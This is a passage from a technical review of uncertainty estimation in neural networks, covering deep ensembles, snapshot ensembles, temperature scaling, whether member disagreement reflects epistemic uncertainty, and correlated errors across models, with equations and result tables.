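Consistency can be a useful sign of correctness without being the same thing, and this is the best reply to Chen and colleagues' argument. A model that has learned a fact tends to repeat it, while a model that is guessing often gives different answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies reported high AUROCs for such methods, and those scores measure how well uncertainty predicts correctness, not consistency. An image classifier's softmax confidence also comes entirely from the model, yet it can be used to detect many errors.

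Chen and colleagues answer that easy cases dominate AUROC, and that the methods fail on confident hallucinations, false answers that the model gives consistently. They are right that semantic entropy can't detect these errors, but how much this matters depends on how common the errors are, which the clustering argument alone can't establish. They exempt ensembles of separately trained models, the probabilities of individual words or word pieces, and classifiers trained on examples of right and wrong answers from this criticism.

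A proposed stricter test measures the share of errors a method flags when it may flag almost no right answers, for example fewer than 0.1%. This would reveal a method that misses most errors, but it has the same weakness as AUROC when the models differ. With no false alarms allowed, model A from the earlier example would score 50% and model B 0%. Yet after A declines its 50 flagged inputs, both models give 50 wrong answers, and B gives 50 more right ones.

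## How much ensembles improve in-domain scores

Ensembles did well in several of the comparisons above, both on log-likelihood and at assigning lower confidence to wrong answers. Some of that gain may come from the extra computation, so measuring the effect of averaging requires controlling for compute as well as temperature.

### What each technique averages over

The techniques all average predictions from several weight settings, but they differ in where they get those settings. A deep ensemble trains its networks independently, and they usually end in different modes, which are separate regions of weight settings that fit the training data well.

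Snapshot ensembles take all their members from one long training run. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, starts each cycle high and falls almost to zero over about 40 epochs. The engineer saves the weights at the end of the cycle and raises the learning rate again, which can move the network from its current mode to another. Cyclical SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) uses similar cycles, but adds random noise to some training steps and saves three sets of weights per cycle.

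Fast geometric ensembling and SWAG stay closer to one solution. Fast geometric ensembling adds training cycles of only two or four epochs, and SWAG fits a Gaussian to weights collected at a constant learning rate. Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation only add noise around a single solution.

### Counting in independent networks

A calibrated negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.843 means little by itself, because a good score on one dataset would be a poor score on another. Ashukha and colleagues therefore translate scores into numbers of independently trained networks. The deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) of method $m$ with $k$ samples is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well:

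$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k)=\min\bigl\{\,l\ge 1:\ \mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{DE}}(l)\ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\bigr\}$$

CLL is the average calibrated log-likelihood, and DE stands for a deep ensemble. Linear interpolation between whole numbers of networks allows fractional values.

On ImageNet, one network had a calibrated NLL of 0.935, and an ensemble of five independent networks had 0.823. Ten snapshots, which take ten passes per image, reached 0.843. This corresponds to a DEE of 3.2, meaning the snapshots improved the score about as much as three independent networks would have.

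DEE can't go below 1, so it doesn't show when a method does worse than a single network. On ImageNet, five samples from the Laplace approximation had a calibrated NLL of 0.948, slightly worse than one ordinary network's, but their DEE was still 1.0.

Large values of DEE also exaggerate small differences, because most of the gain comes from the first few networks. Going from one network to five improved the ImageNet score by 0.112, but going from ten to fifty, which raises DEE from 10 to 50, improved it by only 0.017.

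### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Ashukha and colleagues trained 1,024 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (128 of each of four designs on each dataset) and another 50 on ImageNet. They built deep ensembles from these networks and compared the other techniques with them, mostly training each technique with the settings from the paper that introduced it. The CIFAR column shows the range of DEE across both datasets and all the designs tested.

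| Technique | CIFAR, 100 samples | ImageNet, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 6.2–100 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 4.1–28.2 | not tested |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 2.9–9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 2.0–6.0 | not tested |
| Variational inference | 1.3–2.6 | 1.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.1–1.6 | 1.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.1–1.5 | not tested |

A hundred passes with dropout improved the score less than a second independent network would have. Techniques that move further from a single solution broadly rank higher, and Ashukha and colleagues conclude that exploring different modes is crucial. They found the same ordering when they based the deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) on other metrics. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still rated deep ensembles as the gold standard, and also found that methods covering several modes consistently gave the best uncertainty estimates.

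The techniques also differ in training budget, not only in how they explore modes. Training a hundred snapshots takes 4,000 epochs, compared with 300 or 400 for one ordinary CIFAR network. Snapshot ensembles usually outperform cyclical SGLD, and Ashukha and colleagues attribute this mostly to the snapshot ensembles' larger training budget.

Deep ensembles led with one exception, WideResNet on CIFAR-10, where about 70 snapshots were enough to reach a DEE of 100. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the independent networks were undertrained, and that longer training or a different learning-rate schedule would have helped them. If so, the snapshots scored high partly because the deep ensemble was weak. The difference was also small, with a calibrated NLL of 0.090 for 100 snapshots and 0.095 for just ten independent networks.

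Snapshot ensembles had the opposite problem on ImageNet, where their DEE rose only from 4.0 to 4.2 between 25 and 50 samples, probably because the training settings were unsuitable. A DEE therefore depends on how well tuned both the technique and the deep ensemble used for comparison are.

### Training cost against prediction cost

DEE compares techniques by the number of passes they need for each prediction. Counting training as well can change which technique looks cheapest.

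Training one VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 took 400 epochs. An ensemble of ten snapshots of 40 epochs each took the same total and had a deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) of 4.7, meaning it scored about as well as 4.7 independently trained networks. Training five independent networks would take 2,000 epochs. But the snapshot ensemble needs twice as much storage as those five networks, and ten forward passes per prediction instead of five.

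With ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, an ensemble of 100 snapshots took 4,000 epochs to train and had a deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) of only 6.2, meaning it scored about as well as six independently trained networks. Seven independent networks would have scored slightly better after 2,100 epochs, with 7 passes per prediction instead of 100.

On average over the CIFAR experiments, snapshot ensembles, cyclical SGLD and fast geometric ensembling matched deep ensembles with two to five times fewer training epochs. But they could need up to 25 times as much computation at prediction time to reach the same score. Ashukha and colleagues warn that the training advantage can disappear if the settings are poorly chosen. A research group that trains many models and uses each one briefly may still prefer snapshot ensembles, while a company whose model answers millions of requests will care more about the computation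 each prediction takes.

### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation improved large ImageNet ensembles once they had a fitted temperature, and it can also improve a single network without further training. The table gives the calibrated NLL on ImageNet, with a new random crop for each augmented pass.

| Method | 5 passes | 10 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no augmentation | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
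| One network, augmented | 0.900 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| Variational inference, augmented | 0.905 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| Laplace approximation, augmented | 0.906 | 0.855 | 0.809 |
| Independent networks, no augmentation | 0.823 | 0.805 | 0.788 |
| Independent networks, augmented | 0.855 | 0.793 | 0.739 |

One network with 50 augmented passes reached 0.805, the same score as ten independent networks without augmentation. It needed a tenth of the training and storage, but five times as many passes. With the same number of passes, the independent networks scored better.

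Augmentation made the five-network ensemble worse, probably because five random crops are too few for the bad ones to average out. With fifty networks, the gain from augmentation was about four times as large as with ten.

Variational inference and the Laplace approximation did no better than a single network once all three used augmentation. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, augmentation nearly eliminated variational inference's lead. Using ten samples, variational inference scored 0.184 against a single network's 0.223 without augmentation, and 0.169 against 0.174 with it (lower is better). A paper that compares a Bayesian method with one unaugmented pass through a network may therefore credit the method with a gain that random crops and flips could provide.

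Deep ensembles improved less with augmentation on CIFAR, and sometimes got slightly worse. Ashukha and colleagues think this is because CIFAR images are so small that few alterations are useful. Augmentation must also preserve the right answer, and flipping an image of a handwritten letter might not.

### Why averaging calibrated networks lowers confidence too much

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and two calibrated networks both give "cat" a probability of 0.8. If their evidence is independent once the true class is known, each network multiplies the odds of "cat" by four:

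$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}=16,\qquad \frac{16}{16+1}\approx 0.94$$

Together, the networks justify a confidence of 0.94, but their average is still 0.8. If the second network is instead an exact copy of the first, it adds no evidence and 0.8 is right. Networks that learned from the same examples usually fall between these two cases, so their average tends to be underconfident.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove a related result that doesn't require independent evidence. For an ensemble of $K$ networks that chooses class $\hat y$ on input $x$, the proof starts from the inequality

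$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(\hat y\mid x)\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_c\,p_k(c\mid x)$$

1. A network's probability for the ensemble's answer can't exceed its probability for its own favourite answer. The ensemble's confidence is therefore at most the average of its members' confidences.
2. If every member is calibrated on average, the members' average confidence equals their average accuracy.
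3. The ensemble's average confidence is therefore at most the average accuracy of its members.

If an ensemble and its members are all calibrated, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average. Ensembles usually are more accurate, so an ensemble of calibrated members is usually underconfident. This holds even for the weakest kind of calibration, in which average confidence equals accuracy over the whole test set.

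### Calibrating before or after averaging

Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measured this effect with residual networks trained on all of CIFAR-100:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE in points | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with a fitted temperature | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 |
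| Average of the temperature-scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Average of the original networks, then a fitted temperature | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 |

Calibrating each network before averaging their predictions gave the ensemble the worst ECE in the table. Averaging lowers confidence, and the uncalibrated networks' overconfidence had partly offset this. Fitting one temperature after averaging gave the best NLL and a low ECE.

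Most of the ensemble's gain in NLL remained after temperature scaling. Giving the single networks their own temperatures lowered their NLL only from 1.17 to 1.07, while the ensemble reached 0.770. The rise in accuracy from 70.8% to 78.4% probably explains much of the gain.

Ensembles often improve calibration when their members are overconfident, but training methods that lower confidence can reverse the effect. Mixup, for example, trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, and often makes it underconfident. When Rahaman and Thiery combined mixup with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100, averaging raised the ECE from 4.9 to 9.1 points.

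Calibrating before averaging can also work if all the members share one temperature, chosen so that their average is calibrated. This leaves the individual networks slightly overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery found that this method works about as well as fitting a temperature after averaging.

The order mattered less in Wu and Gales's CIFAR-100 experiments, which compared separate temperatures applied before averaging with one temperature applied afterwards. For the old LeNet design, ECE was 3.2 points with separate temperatures and 2.2 with a single one, but for three newer designs the ECEs differed by at most about 0.3 points. Wu and Gales chose the temperatures to minimize ECE, which could worsen the NLL. For one DenseNet, fitting a temperature after averaging improved ECE from 2.5 to 1.8 points but raised the NLL from 0.670 to 0.685.

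Newer evidence from several kinds of data also favours calibrating the ensemble as a whole. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) tested ensembles of four or eight networks on images, molecular graphs, tables and news articles. On images, calibrating each member separately improved the members but worsened the ensemble's ECE. One shared temperature improved ECE on images, tables and text, though often only modestly, and sometimes worsened it on graphs.

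The networks that form the best ensemble may not be the best individually. Fredsgaard and Schmidt got better ensembles when they used the ensemble's validation loss, instead of each member's, to decide when to stop training. The members trained for longer, and their individual NLL generally got worse. Temperature scaling then gave no significant further benefit. Most comparisons use training settings chosen for single networks, so they may slightly underestimate how well ensembles can perform.

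### Comparisons that account for computation

Some newer methods try to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single network. *NeuroTrails* trains a network with several heads, which make separate predictions, and removes most of the connections between units. *NeuroTrails* (2025) compares it with other methods on an image classification task, with costs relative to one ordinary network:

| Method | Training cost | Prediction cost | Accuracy | NLL |
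|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 1 | 76.1% | 0.943 |
| Four independent networks | 4 | 4 | 77.5% | 0.877 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 1.10 | 1.10 | 76.7% | 0.944 |
| MIMO, two members | 1 | 1 | 77.5% | 0.887 |
| NeuroTrails, three heads | 1.10 | 0.67 | 78.1% | 0.861 |

MIMO's single network got most of the improvement that four networks gave, with the computation of one. NeuroTrails did better than the full ensemble with about a sixth of the computation for prediction. These are ordinary NLLs, so temperature may account for some of the differences. Computation here is measured in arithmetic operations, and the real saving would be smaller on the many chips that can't take full advantage of missing connections.

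BatchEnsemble hardly changed the NLL. Its members share most of their weights and differ only by small adjustments to each layer. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that it closely matched a single network in both accuracy and calibration, so a method can have several nominal members without improving on one network.

Fine-tuned language models gain less from deep ensembles, because all the members usually start from the same pretrained model. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that averaging several fine-tuned models helps much less than averaging networks trained from scratch. It proposes pairing a large model with a much smaller one, which adds only 10–20% more computation.

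Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, tested such pairs on multiple-choice questions. They add the two models' logits after multiplying each set by its own weight:

$$z_{\text{pair}}=\alpha\,z_{\text{large}}+\beta\,z_{\text{small}}$$

They fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by minimizing the NLL on held-out questions, so the weights also perform temperature scaling. The table shows their results on CommonsenseQA for Qwen2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, paired with a 1.5-billion-parameter version.

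| Method | Prediction cost | NLL | ECE in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large model | 1 | 2.557 | 14.4 |
| One large model with a fitted temperature | 1 | 0.525 | 3.5 |
| Ensemble of two large models | 2 | 1.925 | 10.4 |
| Large and small pair | 1.22 | 0.473 | 2.8 |
| BLoB | about 10 | 0.361 | 2.0 |

The ensemble of two scored much worse than one model with a fitted temperature, and it took twice the compute. This comparison mostly measures overconfidence, because the ensemble had no temperature of its own. Scaling matters a lot for the ensemble. With both weights fixed at 0.5, its NLL was 1.489 instead of 0.473.

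Comparing the pair with the temperature-scaled model is fairer, since both were fitted to held-out data. The pair had better NLL in all 24 combinations of models and datasets. Accuracy changed little. With the main pair, at least 89% of the gain on the six datasets came from questions where the answer stayed the same. So the small model mostly improved the large model's confidence estimates and corrected few of its mistakes.

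BLoB, which uses variational inference during fine-tuning, did best on CommonsenseQA but used about eight times as much compute as the pair. On ARC-Challenge, it did worse than the temperature-scaled single model, with an NLL of 1.347 compared to 0.496.

Ensembles can also help when training data are scarce but computation is plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They estimated that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as its size increased indefinitely. Averaging the logits of three 300-million-parameter models gave a loss below that limit. They estimated that the ensemble's loss would approach 3.34 as the number of models grew without limit.

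These comparisons are based on total number of parameters, which roughly determines the computation needed for a prediction but not for training. The best settings used 16 epochs for a model with 300 million parameters and 8 for one with 600 million, so training two of the smaller models took about twice as much computation as training one of the larger. Distillation can remove much of the prediction computation afterwards. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement.

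### How the gain depends on the data

Exponentiating the difference between two NLLs, $\exp(\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{single}}-\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{ensemble}})$, gives the ratio of the probabilities that the ensemble and the single network assign to the true class, as a geometric average. In the calibrated scores from Ashukha and colleagues, ten independent networks gave the true class about 14% more probability than one network did on ImageNet. With VGG16, the gain was 34% on CIFAR-100 but only 8% on CIFAR-10, where a single network already does well.

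On graph data, such as networks of linked web pages, the gain can be close to zero. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensembles of five models improved the likelihood by less than 1% on classification tasks. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results, and ECE sometimes got worse.

Ensembles also added little accuracy in a study of brain tumour scans, *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026). The study combined networks of several designs, but they made largely the same mistakes. No ensemble was significantly more accurate than the best single network, and at least 97.8% of each ensemble's answers matched that network's. The simple average of the networks did have the lowest ECE of all the methods tested, at 1.9 points. A hospital could reasonably use an ensemble for its better calibration, but it should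 first check whether recalibrating the best single network would do as well.

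## Whether disagreement among ensemble members measures uncertainty

In the brain tumour study, networks of several designs made largely the same mistakes. This is a problem for the many people who, besides averaging an ensemble's predictions, measure how far its members disagree on each input and treat disagreement as a sign of the ensemble's uncertainty.

The argument for using disagreement to measure uncertainty is that all members are trained to fit the same examples, so they should agree on inputs that resemble those examples. On unfamiliar inputs, the training examples don't constrain their answers, so their different random starts should lead to different answers. If so, an ensemble provides information that a single network can't.

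Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. A network that has seen very few foxes has epistemic uncertainty about a clear photograph of one. If the photograph is too blurred for anyone to identify the animal, the uncertainty is aleatoric. Training on more labelled photographs of foxes would help with the clear photograph but not with the blurred one. Researchers usually treat disagreement between ensemble members as epistemic uncertainty, and the average of each member's own uncertainty as aleatoric.

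### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, measure the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ by

$$U(p)=1-\sum_{c}p(c)^2$$

This is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the prediction would differ. It is zero when one class has all the probability.

Let $p_k$ be the prediction of member $k$ out of $K$, and $\bar p$ the average prediction. Ensemble diversity, $D$, is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes. A variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so

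$$D=\frac1K\sum_{k}\sum_c p_k(c)^2-\sum_c\bar p(c)^2$$

The members' average uncertainty is $1-\frac1K\sum_k\sum_c p_k(c)^2$. Adding this to $D$ cancels the squares of the individual predictions and leaves the uncertainty of the ensemble:

$$U(\bar p)=D+\frac1K\sum_k U(p_k)$$

The table applies this to ensembles of two networks that choose between cat and dog.

| Members' probabilities for cat | Ensemble's probability | Ensemble uncertainty | Diversity | Average member uncertainty |
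|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Entropy splits in the same way. If two members predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the ensemble's entropy is 0.611, of which 0.102 comes from disagreement and 0.509 is the members' average entropy.

The ensembles in the first two rows get the same log-likelihood, Brier score and calibration error because these scores depend only on the averaged probabilities, which are the same for both. A good in-domain score therefore can't show that an ensemble has divided its uncertainty correctly between missing knowledge and noise.

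### Diversity as the gain from averaging

For the Brier score, diversity is exactly the amount by which the ensemble beats its average member:

$$\mathrm{BS}(\bar p,y)=\frac1K\sum_k \mathrm{BS}(p_k,y)-D$$

In the earlier example, the two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. If the picture shows a cat, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26, and the ensemble scores 0.18. If it shows a dog, the members' scores average 1.06 and the ensemble scores 0.98. In both cases, the ensemble's score is 0.08 lower than the members' average.

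Diversity therefore measures how much averaging helps, and it is the same whether the ensemble's answer is right or wrong. Averaging also can't make the log-likelihood worse than the members' average, but the gain in log-likelihood depends on the true class, at 0.04 for a cat and 0.29 for a dog.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Suppose five networks all give "dog" a probability of 0.98 on a picture of a cat. Their diversity is zero and the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.04. Both values would be the same if the networks made these predictions on a picture of a dog. The Brier score is 1.92, close to the worst possible score of 2, but computing it requires the label.

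Adding more members of the same kind would not help. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) proposes a different measure of epistemic uncertainty and proves that it is also zero when all members make identical predictions, however many members there are. Any measure based only on disagreement has this limitation.

Members of a deep ensemble can make the same mistakes even though they are trained separately, because they share the same training examples and usually the same design. If most dogs in the training photographs stood on grass, every member could learn to associate grass with dogs. The more often members share mistakes, the less useful their disagreement is as a warning.

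### Comparing diversity on familiar and shifted images

Abe and colleagues tested whether diversity responds to unfamiliar data in its own right. They used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. The shifted images included newly collected versions of both test sets, ImageNet pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, and artificially corrupted images.

Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, as earlier studies had found. But single networks are also less certain on shifted images, and members tend to disagree more where each is uncertain. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. If disagreement reflects unfamiliarity independently of that average, it should still be higher on the shifted images.

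It was nearly identical. In every comparison, the difference in average diversity was only a few percentage points, statistically insignificant, or both.

An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose diversity averages 0.01 on images where the members are confident and 0.10 on images where they are uncertain. If the members are uncertain on 20% of familiar images and 50% of shifted images, average diversity rises from 0.028 to 0.055, but a single network's uncertainty would have shown the same change.

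An ensemble would add the most information when its members are each confident but contradict one another, as with the probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 in the table. The result implies that, at a given level of member uncertainty, such contradictions are about as common on familiar images as on shifted ones.

Some models do pass this test. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a model that can compute its uncertainty exactly, to 25 points between 0 and 5 on a line. Its epistemic uncertainty was much higher between −5 and 0, where it had no data, even when they held the noise level fixed. They advise caution about using deep ensembles to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

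The experiment compares familiar images with shifted ones, not right answers with wrong ones, so it doesn't show that disagreement is useless for finding errors. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, those with more disagreement could still have more errors.

### Whether one larger network can replace an ensemble

Abe and colleagues also asked whether an ensemble improves predictions for different images than a larger network does. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks with one wider network that had almost the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR10.1, a newly collected test set. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet18. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1.

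Part of this correlation arises because the ensemble and the wider network are both compared with the same single ResNet18, so an image on which it did badly leaves both a lot of room to improve. Abe and colleagues ran control comparisons to address this and found that the ensemble and the wider network were about as similar as two ensembles of equal performance. They conclude that diversity mostly indicates how much a larger network would improve the prediction for an image.

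An experiment by Ovadia and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They had found that ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate and best calibrated on strongly corrupted images, and wanted to know whether this was simply because ten networks have more capacity than one. They doubled the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, in a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The larger networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the original ones under medium to high shift. Ovadia and colleagues took this as evidence that capacity alone did not explain the ensembles' good calibration.

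Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a network, while Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched the ensemble's in-domain performance. Doubling the filters gives a network about four times as many weights, whereas an ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network. If the doubled networks did not match the ensemble in domain, Abe and colleagues' account would explain why they also did not match it under shift, since it holds that shifted performance follows in-domain performance.

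Theory also suggests that testing only a modest increase in size may not be enough. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) studies models that compute random features of the input and train only the weights on those features. If each model has more features than training examples, the average of infinitely many of them is the same as one model with infinitely many features. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary deep networks, but the paper reports similar behaviour when comparing deep ensembles with single large networks.

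Ovadia and colleagues' control therefore shows that making a network somewhat larger doesn't reliably reproduce the benefits of an ensemble, but it doesn't show that those benefits require disagreement between separate networks. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve performance, since it isn't always easy to find a single network that performs as well as an ensemble.

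### Why more diversity can make an ensemble worse

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether training ensemble members to disagree improves the ensemble, as it might if diversity equals the gain from averaging. They trained nearly 600 ensembles with an added loss term that either rewarded or penalized disagreement.

Rewarding disagreement helped ensembles of very small networks but consistently harmed ensembles of larger ones such as ResNet18. Penalizing disagreement usually did not harm the ensembles of larger networks and sometimes helped them.

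Large networks are confident and right on most images, and ensemble members can disagree about such an image only if some of them give the right answer a lower probability. Suppose two members both give the true class a probability of 0.98, and one then drops to 0.78. Diversity rises from 0 to 0.02, but the members' average Brier score worsens by 0.048, so the ensemble's score worsens by 0.028.

Some ways of adding diversity don't have this drawback, such as combining networks of different designs. In a comparison of over 1,000 ensembles built from 304 networks, these mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of a single design. Using stronger networks helped far more, although they usually disagreed less. Low diversity may therefore mean that the members are good, so comparing the average diversity of two ensembles doesn't show which has the better uncertainty estimates.

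### How training changes the amount of disagreement

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that disagreement in a deep ensemble reflects the members' random initializations, though it still describes deep ensembles as a strong baseline. The amount of disagreement may therefore depend on training choices unrelated to how much information the data contain.

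Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which disagreement among ensemble members disappears. A machine has a hidden switch that makes it give a positive result 90% of the time in one position and 10% of the time in the other. The available measurements contain no information about the switch's position, so the best prediction is a 50% chance of a positive result.

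The epistemic uncertainty is the information someone would gain by learning the switch's position. It equals the entropy of a 50% prediction minus that of a 90% prediction, or 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. An ensemble could represent this if half its members predicted 90% and the other half 10%, but well-trained networks all learn to predict 50%. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks, their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

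The trained ensemble is right to predict 50%, so it isn't overconfident, but it misclassifies the uncertainty as noise. This matters when deciding what data to collect, because a few trials of the machine would reveal the switch, while more measurements of the same kind never would. The common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which data.

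Young's other case is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble. It uses linear models with more weights than training examples, so that many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. The variance of the members' predictions on an input $x$ is then

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the typical size of the random starting weights, and $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ in directions the training examples do not cover. Doubling the starting weights quadruples the disagreement, even with the same data. If the true weights have typical size $\tau$, the correct variance has $\tau^2$ in place of $\alpha^2$.

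Young concludes that disagreement measures the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty. This holds for the size of the disagreement, but in this example the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty. Disagreement is zero where the training examples determine the answer and grows in directions they don't constrain, as the original argument for ensembles predicts. Real networks may not follow this pattern as closely.

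Long training can also remove nearly all disagreement. *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2025) studied ensembles whose 100 members share most of one network and differ only in the last layer. In some but not all experiments, diversity started high and fell almost to zero as training continued, so the ensemble made nearly the same predictions as a single network.

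### Graph networks that learn nearly the same function

Fully separate neural networks can also agree almost completely. Graph neural networks make a prediction for each node in a graph by combining information from the nodes connected to it. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* attributes the small gains from ensembling these networks to a lack of disagreement among the members, which it calls epistemic collapse.

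The clearest failure came when the models had to fill in missing traffic speeds on a road network. Each model predicted a bell curve of possible speeds for every location. The baseline in the first row used the same bell curve everywhere.

| Method | NLL | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 | 13.6 |
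| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the road network | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the baseline, but its uncertainty estimates were so poor that its negative log-likelihood (NLL) was much worse. Its estimated uncertainty was low almost everywhere, while the Gaussian process's uncertainty grew with distance from the known speeds. On the other datasets, however, ensembles beat the baseline.

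Averaging the members' weights into one network generally gave worse results than using a single member, which suggests that training had led them to different solutions. Yet these solutions made nearly the same predictions. Ashukha and colleagues had attributed the success of deep ensembles on images to their members reaching different solutions, but different weights do not guarantee different predictions.

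The paper offers a partial explanation. Graph networks tend to make similar predictions for neighbouring points, and all members fit the known values. The members therefore agree at the known points, and their disagreement can grow only slowly between them. If they fit the known values exactly, their total variance over all points $v$ obeys

$$\sum_v \mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(v)\bigr)\;\le\;\frac{\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda_U}$$

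Here $f(v)$ is a member's prediction at point $v$, and roughness is the sum of squared differences between predictions at neighbouring points. The members' average roughness is at most $\rho$, and $\mathcal E_{\min}$ is the lowest roughness possible for predictions that fit the known values. $\lambda_U$ is small when some points are poorly connected to those with known values.

Suppose a road has three points in a row, with known speeds of 50 and 52 at the ends. A prediction of $x$ in the middle has a roughness of $(x-50)^2+(52-x)^2$, which has a minimum of 2 at $x=51$. Since $\lambda_U=2$ for this road, members with an average roughness of at most 2.5 have a variance of at most $(2.5-2)/\lambda_U=0.25$, or a standard deviation of at most 0.5. This limit would be the same if a traffic jam had cut the true speed in the middle to 20.

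### Crash predictions with a shared error

Engineers test car designs in crash simulations, but these are slow, so they train neural networks to predict the results. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained ten networks to predict how far a point on a bumper beam moves during an impact. Chavare trained them on 85 simulations with different steel thicknesses and tested them on five more.

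The ensemble's predictions were accurate, with an average error of 2.89%. Chavare then drew a band extending two standard deviations of the members' predictions on either side of their average. Such a band should contain the simulated position about 95% of the time, but it did so only 42.2% of the time.

Accurate ensemble members can produce uncertainty bands that are much too narrow when they share an error. Member $k$'s prediction can be written as $y+b+e_k$, where $y$ is the true value, $b$ is the error that all members share, and $e_k$ is the member's own error. Subtracting the ensemble's average prediction leaves $e_k-\bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the average of the members' own errors. The shared error $b$ cancels, so it does not affect the spread of the predictions.

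In two of the five test simulations, nearly all the members agreed, so the uncertainty bands were only 2.4 and 3.7 millimetres wide and contained the simulated position 5% and 6% of the time. Coverage was about 66% in the other three, mostly because one of the ten networks had trained badly and its poor predictions widened the bands to 10 or 11 millimetres.

Monte Carlo dropout, with dropout rates learned during training, had a larger average error of 4.50%. Its bands averaged about 14 millimetres wide and always contained the simulated position, so they were too wide for the 95% target. Five simulations and one point on the beam are too few to establish which method is better in general, but the comparison does show that a shared error can leave an accurate ensemble severely overconfident.

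*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that replace engineering simulations, warns against treating an ensemble's spread as a calibrated range of error. It notes that measuring disagreement does not explicitly compare a new input with the training data.

### Shared wrong answers across language models

Earlier studies found that even language models from different companies give the same wrong answer more often than they would if their errors were independent. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4%. With three equally likely wrong options per question, they will choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3% of questions.

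Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail more independently. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well a file-compression program compressed two models' answers together, since answers with a similar structure compress better together than apart. They corrected for length and character frequency by repeating the calculation on shuffled text.

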